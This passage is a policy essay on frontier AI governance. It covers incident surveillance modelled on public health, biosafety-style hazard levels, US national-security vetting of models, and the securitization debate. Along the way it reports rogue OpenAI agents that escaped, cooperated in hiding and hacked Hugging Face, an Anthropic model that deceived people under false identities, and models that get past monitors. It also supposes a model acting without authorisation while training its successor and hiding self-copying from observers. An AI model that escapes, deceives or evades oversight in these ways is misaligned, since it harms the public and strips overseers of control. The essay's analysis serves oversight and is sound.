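NEPA would probably not apply to the developer in the test case. The developer is private and needs no federal permit to use its own model, so there is no major federal action. If a federal agency were paying for much of the work and directing it, a court might decide differently. A citizen who learned of the unauthorised actions could describe a more credible threat than Wagner could, but would still have to persuade a judge that the harm was more than speculative.

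SB 53 would apply to the developer if it does business in California and its model is above the threshold. The summary of internal risks that the developer sends to the state should cover a model that acts without authorisation while building its successor. People outside the company might first learn of the problem from this summary, up to three months after the tests. California could then penalise the developer for breaking its own framework or lying about the risk, but it could not use SB 53 to order the developer to stop if the framework allowed the work.

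Neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's report provides a comparison of alternatives. If one were required, the developer would have to estimate in writing, before using the model to work on its successor, how much longer the work would take with an older model, with restricted access, or after a pause to investigate. If restricted access would use up only three weeks of a lead of several months, managers would struggle to justify carrying on as before, and an auditor could easily see how short the delay was. The developer would have to keep much of the comparison confidential so that the rival could not learn from it. Under a law like NEPA, the developer could still choose the riskiest option.

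## Public-health surveillance and biosafety levels for AI

Epidemiologists watch a whole population, count who falls ill and look for what the sick have in common. Some researchers now want to count AI incidents in this way, whereas a company's risk report covers only that company's models. Developers and policymakers have also borrowed from another part of public health, the graded safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

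### How counting can reveal a cause

Public-health surveillance follows a cycle in which officials define what counts as a case, compare the number of cases with the number of people exposed, search for the cause, change something that affects the whole population, and keep counting cases to see whether the change helped.

The physician John Snow used most of this cycle during the London cholera epidemic of 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same districts, one from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage and the other from cleaner water upstream. Over seven weeks, Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among the first company's customers and 37 among the second's. This showed which water supply to change, about 30 years before Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium. The method can find the source of a harm without a full theory of it, which makes it very attractive for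 a danger like AI, whose mechanisms are partly conjectural.

A case of AI harm is harder to define than a cholera death. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, start from a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. In their main example, they ask in how many conversations each year an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

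### Why a count needs a denominator

Suppose reported incidents rise from 200 to 400 in a year while use grows from 100 million tasks to 300 million. The rate falls by a third, from 2 per million tasks to about 1.33, although a journalist could truthfully write that the number of incidents had doubled.

Mengesha and colleagues found this pattern in their chatbot example. Because no source gives the numbers directly, they combined estimates of how many people use chatbots with OpenAI's figures on how often users show signs of suicidal planning and how well its models respond. They estimate that the relevant conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%. They classify the trend as "mitigating", although their simulation gives that label a probability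 of only 59%. The result also depends heavily on OpenAI's data about its own models, which they applied to every other chatbot.

News reports alone would have given a very different picture. An automated search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, found 2 harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarised large numbers of conversations.

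The total risk of an AI catastrophe can rise even as the risk per task falls. If the chance that a task starts a catastrophe falls by a third but the number of tasks triples, the overall chance doubles, because 3 × 2/3 = 2. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot needs to know the risk per task, but the public needs to know the total because it bears the risk of a catastrophe however it starts.

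### Checking an incident database against crash records

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, ask whether officials could manage without exact rates. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments with poor data often matched their measures to the phase of the epidemic. The researchers propose six phases for each type of AI incident:

| Phase | What the evidence shows |
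|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, which may only mean that nobody has detected any |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | A steady, high rate that safeguards have not reduced |
| Endemic and mitigated | Continuing incidents, but fewer and milder ones for the amount of use |
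| Rare and mitigated | Infrequent, mild incidents and working controls |

An incident type can also move backwards, for instance when a safeguard stops working.

The researchers tested whether news reports can reveal the right phase by studying self-driving car collisions, which have a reliable official count. Companies that test these cars in California must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers corrected the news-based series for reporting delays, then sorted each month into a phase twice, once using the AI Incident Database and once using the state's records.

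The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of the 85 months that both series covered. Chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts the part due to chance:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, but the state's records put none of those months in the first phase. Journalists cover fatal crashes for weeks and ignore scraped bumpers, so the database tracked newsworthiness better than danger.

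Abraham and colleagues conclude that people who know the industry should declare the phase, with statistics as one input. They tried this by reading the news reports themselves, without convening a panel, and picked out three turning points: the first Californian incident involving the robotaxi company Waymo in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after a crash in 2023. They judged that two of these dates matched important shifts in risk. The result is promising, but the test was weak because they had already analysed the state's official figures. A better test would give the same reports to several experts who had never seen those figures.

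Their second study, of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), had no official count to check against. It covered 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a rough measure of exposure, the researchers used the number of "stars" that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for this and for media attention, they found a rise beginning in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged, with no return to the old level in the next 43 months. The timing held up when they varied their assumptions, but stars are a poor guide to how often people use a tool. Under their six-phase rules, the later period would have been labelled "mitigated", but the researchers judged it "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the problem.

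The two studies differ most in what happened after the harm became obvious. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended its self-driving tests at once. Nobody could suspend deepfake software, because thousands of anonymous users had already copied it. Deepfake risk fell clearly after TikTok changed its rules in 2020, but the researchers found no such benefit from later measures, even ones as broad as the EU's AI Act. A frontier model is closer to Uber's cars while it stays on its developer's servers, and closer to the deepfake software once its weights are published, because others can then copy it.

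The phases fit catastrophic risk awkwardly, because a catastrophe that has never happened would stay in the first phase until it did. Abraham and colleagues warn that a lack of recorded incidents does not prove safety, yet they suggest that harms with no recorded incidents may need only "passive horizon scanning", so that officials can concentrate on harms that are spreading.

### Harm reduction and public-health ethics

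Public health also offers ways to act on imperfect information. One is harm reduction, best known from drug policy, where clinics hand out clean needles because preventing some infections is better than demanding abstinence they cannot enforce. *AI Governance* (2024), an article in *JMIR Public Health and Surveillance*, applies this reasoning to regulation. Legislators write statutes slowly, and their definitions of AI may be obsolete by the time courts apply them. Industry standards change faster but usually lack penalties. The article proposes starting with industry standards and later attaching legal rewards to them, as American regulators do when they rely on a private body's accreditation of hospitals. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models now works roughly this way.

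The article also argues that medical ethics is a poor guide to AI because it centres on individual consent. Public-health ethics deals with measures that affect everyone at once. The World Health Organization's 2017 guidance on surveillance, for example, weighs the common good, equity, respect for persons and good governance. Public-health ethics is therefore better suited to catastrophic risk, since a developer cannot get consent from several billion people. *AI Governance* does not apply it to catastrophic risk. The paper mentions existential threats only in passing and focuses mainly on racial bias, inequality and access to health data.

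Harm reduction is less persuasive as a reason to begin with voluntary standards. By the summer of 2026, the leading developers had been publishing safety policies for years, and their models still escaped. A needle exchange that prevents half of all infections is a success, and halving the chance of a catastrophe would be worth even more. But the remaining risk would still be far above what people tolerate from a nuclear plant, and harm reduction has no rule for when to stop accepting less than the ideal.

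### The escapes of summer 2026 as early cases

The campaign groups that asked Senate leaders for binding federal rules in September cited warnings from whistleblowers and a wave of incidents that summer. The largest incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, was the escape of its models that led to the hacking of Hugging Face. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that some researchers described it as a warning shot. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (FAS, 2026) mentions another OpenAI agent that got into a data portal of Australia's public health system. In August, *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (CBS News, 2026) described an Anthropic model that had used false identities to deceive real people.

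These reports had political effects. LaCasse (2026) found in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties were floating proposals as worry grew that developers were losing control of their models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also called for stronger industry-wide standards.

OpenAI's staff overlooked the first signs of the attack on Hugging Face for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that hundreds of agents had cooperated and that OpenAI missed several chances to spot them, the earliest in late May. Jackson and Ford found the limits of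 the investigation more alarming than its findings.

These incidents may be early cases of something worse. Only about 1 in 200 polio infections causes permanent paralysis, so a single paralysed child suggests that the virus has infected some 200 people, and health officials treat it as an emergency. The AI incidents similarly showed that models would cross the boundaries of a test, that many agents could cooperate in doing so, and that a leading developer could miss it for weeks, all of which would matter in a real loss of control.

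But nobody knows the ratio of visible to hidden cases for AI, as researchers do for polio. The OpenAI test was also unusual, because the company had asked the models to find ways to attack computer systems and had reduced their safeguards. Their behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how an office assistant with normal safeguards would act. The record is also biased in the other direction, because a model that hid its actions well would not appear in it. The incidents are good evidence about which safeguards fail, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

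Larger collections do not solve this problem. The Loss of Control Observatory, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience project with funding from Britain's AI Security Institute, logged more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The Observatory finds cases in users' posts on X, so its count depends on how many people use AI agents and how many think a strange episode is worth posting. OpenAI's disclosure also came in July and probably made more people look for such cases. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts a rise in monthly media reports, which is ambiguous for the same reasons.

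Compulsory reporting would help, but existing duties are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's reports go to different authorities with no duty to combine or publish them, and that California's law covers only the most serious events at a few developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps. Abraham and colleagues would set deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest, and protect companies that voluntarily report near misses. Without such protection, the company that reported most honestly would appear to be the most dangerous. Regulators should also collect the number of tasks each model performs, or they will have another set of incident counts from which they can't calculate rates.

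### Biosafety levels and their AI imitations

Surveillance detects harm after it begins, whereas laboratory biosafety tries to keep a known danger inside a building. In the United States the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe four levels:

| Level | Example | Typical precautions, added to those of the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing and an ordinary laboratory bench |
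| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that creates splashes or droplets |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Air that flows inwards, and two sets of self-closing doors |
| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone, with sealed cabinets or full-body suits that have their own air supply |

The biosafety level depends on how easily the microbe spreads, how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists. It also depends on the procedure, because growing large volumes of a virus is riskier than testing one blood sample. A laboratory that can't provide the precautions for a level is not allowed to do the work, however valuable it would be.

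Anthropic used this idea in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on biosafety levels. Level 1 covered systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet useful in practice. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left Level 4 undefined. In May 2025 the company applied Level 3 protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did.

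Other developers adopted the same structure without the biological name. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that they typically set capability thresholds that require new safeguards, including stronger protection of model weights.

Two differences from biology weaken the analogy. A model may behave differently when someone is measuring it, unlike a pathogen. Officials wrote the precautions for Ebola after decades of experience with filters, suits and airlocks, but nobody has shown which precautions would contain a model much more capable than today's. A developer that sets its own levels can also redefine one when it becomes inconvenient.

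A public scale would remove that last problem. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy paper from November, proposes that federal agencies define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each one requires. The standards agency NIST would work with the national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would have full access to facilities and models, and would check the safeguards during development.

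The proposal is modeled on the CDC's biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's system for nuclear facilities, which classifies them largely by how much radioactive material a building holds and how far a release could reach. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but an AI examiner would have to infer the hazard from test results. Six months seems enough to agree on levels for misuse, where evaluators can compare a model's help with what a person could find without it. A defensible scale for loss of control would probably take much longer, though a rough one could be introduced sooner and improved after each incident. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also contains principles for grading AI risks, so two incompatible scales may develop.

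Any such scale should account for more than the model. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that the biological risk from AI also depends on users' expertise, intentions and access to laboratory materials. They cite controlled laboratory studies in which a lack of practical skill remained a substantial barrier. Like a pathogen under biosafety levels, the same model might need stricter precautions for some kinds of work than for others.

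### Pathogen research as both a safety and a security problem

The unsigned paper combines nuclear safety, disease control and weapons procurement. Governments have managed research on dangerous pathogens with a similar mixture for years, so the combination need not reflect confusion about what kind of danger AI is.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which natural changes might start a human pandemic. Biosafety specialists worried that the virus could escape, and security officials worried that somebody could use the published papers to make a weapon, a risk that laboratory containment does not address. In December an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. It accepted revised versions three months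 later, and both papers appeared in 2012. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as sensitive technology and made him obtain an export licence before sending it to an American journal.

In 2014 attention moved to accidents after a CDC laboratory sent live anthrax to colleagues who thought it was dead, and government staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. Nobody fell ill, but that October the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In 2017 officials lifted the pause and began reviewing such experiments for laboratory safety and possible misuse before deciding whether to fund them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to the riskiest federally funded experiments until stricter rules were ready, and ended American funding for such work in China and some other countries.

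So the same freezer can be subject to both safety and security controls. Inspectors check the laboratory's airflow and staff training, while the FBI screens people with access to the most dangerous pathogens. Locks, doors and inventories serve both purposes because they help prevent accidents and theft. The two sets of controls conflict over information. Safety specialists want laboratories to publish their accidents so that others can avoid them, but security officials fear that the same details would help an attacker. AI developers face this conflict when they decide how much to reveal about an escape.

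The American rules on this research are also tied largely to federal funding, so privately funded experiments can avoid much of the scrutiny. That gap is tolerable in a field that relies on public grants, but similar rules for AI would leave out nearly all frontier work, which companies fund themselves.

### What contagion explains, and what it leaves out

Some AI failures spread like an infection. Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number R, the average number of new infections that each case causes. Suppose each unauthorised copy of a model made 0.5 further copies on average before someone deleted it. One escape would then produce about two copies in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on), and the outbreak would end. If R were 1.5, the tenth round of copying alone would produce about 58 new copies. A useful policy would be for cloud companies to check their customers and shut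 down suspicious programs quickly, which could push R below 1 without catching every copy.

The comparison with disease fails because AI models can act strategically. Microbes evolve resistance to drugs, but they cannot anticipate an investigator. A capable model might stop copying itself while people were watching, so the R they measured would be too low. The agents in the OpenAI incident also exchanged messages and cooperated rather than infecting one another, which is closer to a conspiracy than an epidemic. Investigators of fraud or espionage have more experience than epidemiologists do with adversaries who hide evidence, and this is the best reason to involve security agencies in what is otherwise a safety problem.

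Surveillance also requires survivable harms that occur often enough to count. Snow's comparison included 1,361 deaths. Biosafety specialists have also learned from survivable accidents. After the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing institute in 2004, it infected nine people and killed one before health workers traced their contacts and stopped it. If each serious AI escape had a probability p of becoming a catastrophe, the average number of survivable escapes before the first catastrophe would be (1 − p) ÷ p. At p = 1 in 1,000, regulators could expect 999 survivable escapes to learn from. At p = 1 in 3, they could expect two, with a one-in-three chance that the first escape would be catastrophic.

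Nobody knows p (this is Knightian uncertainty), and it should rise as models become more capable. It would be highest for a model that waited to escape until it was likely to succeed. Surveillance is therefore most useful now, while escapes are still clumsy. Regulators who wait for a convincing trend may collect most of their data later, when it is least useful.

### The test case under surveillance and a hazard scale

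If the developer in the test case had to report unauthorised actions within 24 hours, a health-style authority would know of the problem almost immediately. Suppose the model took 12 unauthorised actions in 4,000 test tasks, or 3 per 1,000. The authority would need other developers' rates to interpret that figure. If they reported about 0.5 per 1,000 on similar tasks, the authority would know that something was wrong with this model or how the developer had trained it. It could also warn the rival, without naming anyone, to look for the same fault.

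A hazard scale could provide a rule for whether the work may continue, which surveillance does not. Examiners would assign a level based on both the model and its task, and a model helping to build its successor should be rated near the top. The required containment might include no internet access, constant monitoring by people and by a different AI model, and human approval for every change to the successor's training. A developer that could not provide this would have to stop, just as a laboratory without the right protective suits could not study Ebola. A rival developer would need the same containment when its work reached that level.

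The examiners would also have to check whether a model had passed faults to its successor, which airlocks do not prevent. A model that writes code or training data for its successor could pass on a tendency to act without permission, much as a mother can pass an infection to her child before birth. If the fault appeared in the successor, it would be too late to stop it by containing the first model. The examiners would need to test early versions of the successor and compare them with versions trained without the first model's help.

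## National-security vetting of AI models in the United States

Governments took decades to bring security officials into pathogen research. US security officials gained a leading role in vetting frontier models over a few months in 2026, under a president who had rejected almost every rule on AI safety.

### How the safety institutes changed their names

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing frontier models. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with instructions that emphasised cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and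 possible backdoors in foreign models.

The British institute kept working on loss of control after its name changed. Its December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, describes models that solve hard problems without visible reasoning and get past monitors. The American change was part of a wider retreat from regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers to share information about their most powerful models with the government. NOTUS reports that Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Even Biden's safety rule had relied on a security law, the Defense Production Act of 1950.

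### Mythos and the order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology firms. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Anthropic was already fighting the government in court. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it refused to loosen its model's limits on autonomous weapons. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

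Trump was due to sign an order on government vetting of AI models on May 21, but he cancelled the ceremony because he feared the text would endanger America's lead over China. The draft reportedly asked developers to share models for up to 90 days. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, urged him to reconsider. On June 2, Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony, which cut the period to 30 days.

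The text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Security and economic agencies develop a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which ones are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
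3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

The 30-day review period runs up to a model's release to trusted partners, although many reports described it as running up to public release. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. A developer that gave the government access on 1 March could release the model to its partners on 31 March and to everyone else months later.

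The definition of a covered model depends on what the model can do, so a developer cannot escape it by training more efficiently, as it could with the thresholds in California and the EU. But the definition covers only hacking ability. A model that could help design a pathogen, or deceive the people overseeing it, would not qualify if it were mediocre at hacking. Most frontier models are excellent at programming, so this may exclude few of them for now.

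The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House added that it was not overseeing all new models, because it thought doing so would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but warned that the government could use the NSA director's discretion against companies that had angered it.

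### Is the review still voluntary?

Ten days after the signing, the government used a compulsory power on the company Londoño had in mind. The table lists the main events after the order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department puts export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public loses access to Fable |
| June 26 | At the government's request, OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners |
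| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| August 1 | The White House meets its deadline for a review framework but does not publish it |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord with Trump |
| October 15 | The White House task force on AI adopts its charter |
| December 3 | The task force and the six companies set dates for the accord's commitments |

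The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the June measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. A company with a mass-market product cannot easily check every user's nationality, which probably explains why the ban also shut out Americans.

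Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not have created mandatory licensing without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. A statute does authorize export controls, and Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency. The government therefore had less formal legal power to license models than to withdraw one from sale.

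Critics from both sides of American politics concluded that the government had introduced licensing anyway. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and treats the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, had called the order an involuntary preapproval regime before either intervention, and by late June judged that it had been right. OpenAI complied with the request but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

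The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the lack of rules and of a way to appeal. This distinction seems right. The review remains legally voluntary, since no statute penalises a developer for skipping it, but a company that had watched Anthropic lose its main product would hesitate to refuse. The GPT-5.6 delay lasted only 12 days, a small burden compared with the risk of refusing.

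Outsiders can't easily tell how the system has worked since then because the framework remains secret. Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Selected companies reviewed the draft in Washington on August 4, but Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to show it to anyone else. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

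Some details of offensive testing should stay secret, because attackers can learn what to practise from a published hacking test and developers can train their models for it. That reasoning does not apply to the general definition of a covered model, the timetable or the grounds for refusal, and keeping those secret mainly helps the firms that know them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published.

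### The accord and the SI Force

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the September accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that companies training or deploying frontier models are to set up. The first is internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including measures to stop it from accessing other systems in unintended ways. The others are an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord adds no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

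These are ordinary tools of corporate supervision, similar to those used to supervise banks, but the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force responsible for them. He earlier ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. The government calls the task force the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, after Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last of these topics extended a process that began with hacking to at least part of the problem of loss of control.

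*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates set in December. Each company voluntarily pledged to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Each also pledged to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim to hold its first board review by then. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December requirement to hire an auditor before the auditor has examined any models.

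The government's evaluators may also be losing independence. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials at CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Technical staff would find it harder to report an unwelcome test result to that office if it had already promised a company a launch date.

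### The cryptography disclosures

The security frame suited one event at the end of 2026 very well. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both companies said that the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers were unaffected, and that they would finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch.

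This case involves real adversaries. Foreign intelligence services are widely believed to store encrypted messages that they cannot yet read, and knowledge of a weakness could let them read some of the archive. Secrecy also gives network owners time to replace the vulnerable systems. A civilian regulator that had to publish its findings or invite comments would have told attackers where to look.

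Publishing a flaw works better when nobody depends on the broken system. In July, Anthropic published an attack that its model had found on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day. No one had deployed HAWK, so publishing the attack put no users at risk, and it let other cryptographers check the result. The case for secrecy therefore depends on how many systems are in use and how long they take to repair, and it weakens as repairs are completed.

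Security agencies have a conflict of interest. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and a weakness it knows about is useful to it until others repair it. In 2014 the American standards agency NIST withdrew a random-number generator from its recommendations after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a flaw in it. Foreign users also depend on being told about weaknesses. The US briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record. But a hospital in a country without such ties must rely on what the companies and the US government choose to release.

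### How far has AI been securitized?

Before any of these events, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had looked for security language about AI. For their 2025 paper, they analysed 25 texts and sorted passages under 30 codes. They found both threat logic, which justifies emergency action, and risk logic, which supports precaution. The mixture suggests that speakers had not settled on one kind of remedy.

Coding has clear limits. Twenty-five texts are a small sample of a large debate, and a different selection could shift the balance. Two readers may also disagree about whether a sentence on "catastrophic misuse" describes a threat or a risk. Above all, texts show what speakers tried to do, but securitization depends on an audience accepting their claims. To learn whether that happened, researchers have to look at laws, budgets and emergency measures.

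The June order contains the same mixture. Its stated purposes include protecting American inventions from theft by adversaries, which is threat logic. Its clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws is a precaution in line with risk logic, and its promise not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation is ordinary politics. The export controls ten days later were much closer to an emergency measure. So the United States seems to have securitized particular models for short periods, through what Axios' *AI+ Government* calls case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

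### Does the security frame speed up AI?

Many critics think treating AI as a security matter makes the danger worse. They argue that if the main threat is a rival state, every month of caution helps that state, so officials will remove restraints and spend more on development.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a race in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to automate AI research within a few years, thought the American laboratories were badly protected against Chinese spies, and predicted that the government would have to run a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also argued for a healthy lead on safety grounds, because it would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment, whereas a narrow lead would force it to hurry.

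Nathan Sears's 2023 dissertation gives a reason to doubt that this would happen. It traces the failure of appeals to humanity to a contest within each great power, in which the view that rivals endanger the nation prevails over the view that humanity is at risk. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority but would keep its bombs until inspections and penalties were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Each demand made sense for a country that expected the other to cheat, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

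Gideon Futerman applied this reasoning to *Situational Awareness* in a 2024 essay, *Against Aschenbrenner*. Futerman worried that a widely read prediction of an unavoidable race could help cause one, because officials who believe it stop looking for an agreement. The history supports this concern but does not prove it. The atomic talks might have failed whatever anyone wrote, since Stalin had already ordered a bomb.

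The dispute comes down to a comparison that can be written out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-month pause would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 5% to 3%, but raise the chance that a rival reached the same technology first from 20% to 30%. The pause is worthwhile only if

2% × harm from losing control > 10% × harm from losing the race

For a pause to be worthwhile, losing control would have to be more than five times as bad as losing the race. Someone who expects loss of control to kill everyone would probably accept that ratio, while someone who expects a rival's victory to mean permanent tyranny might not. If the rival paused too, the extra 10 percentage points of risk of losing the race would disappear, and the pause would be worthwhile at any ratio. Officials whose job is to anticipate enemies will tend to see losing the race as very harmful and to distrust a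 rival's promise to pause, and both tendencies favour speed.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the assumption that giving up safety rules produces a lasting lead. Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If ideas and methods spread that quickly, a country that drops its safeguards gains a few months' advantage, then its rival does the same and both have less protection. Abiri adds that deregulation does not reliably speed up innovation, and that weaker safeguards harm national security because terrorists can misuse models too. The argument is strong against scrapping safety rules in general, but weaker against Aschenbrenner's plan to guard AI secrets, because better security could slow their spread and lengthen the lead.

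In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established limits on acceptable risk with vague terms of their own. Engineers of nuclear plants and weapons have long worked to such limits. American regulators, for example, aim for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Khlaaf and West also argue that the AI companies and safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and of extinction to justify putting unreliable models into military use. They propose holding those models to established defence standards. Security institutions can therefore be strict about safety, at least where a long engineering tradition requires it.

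The American record of 2026 supports both sides. Trump abandoned the May draft to protect the country's lead over China, and the review period fell by two-thirds. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House celebrates agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees more caution in the two June directives but notes that a stated aim of both is faster adoption of advanced AI. Yet the same officials took Fable off the market. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese developers a victory.

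These effects can coexist because they apply to different activities. Export controls and trusted-partner lists slow the sale of models to the public and to foreigners. They do little to slow research inside a laboratory, and military contracts pay for more of it. The risk of losing control of a model depends most on the pace of that research, so the acceleration argument looks stronger for loss of control than for misuse by customers.

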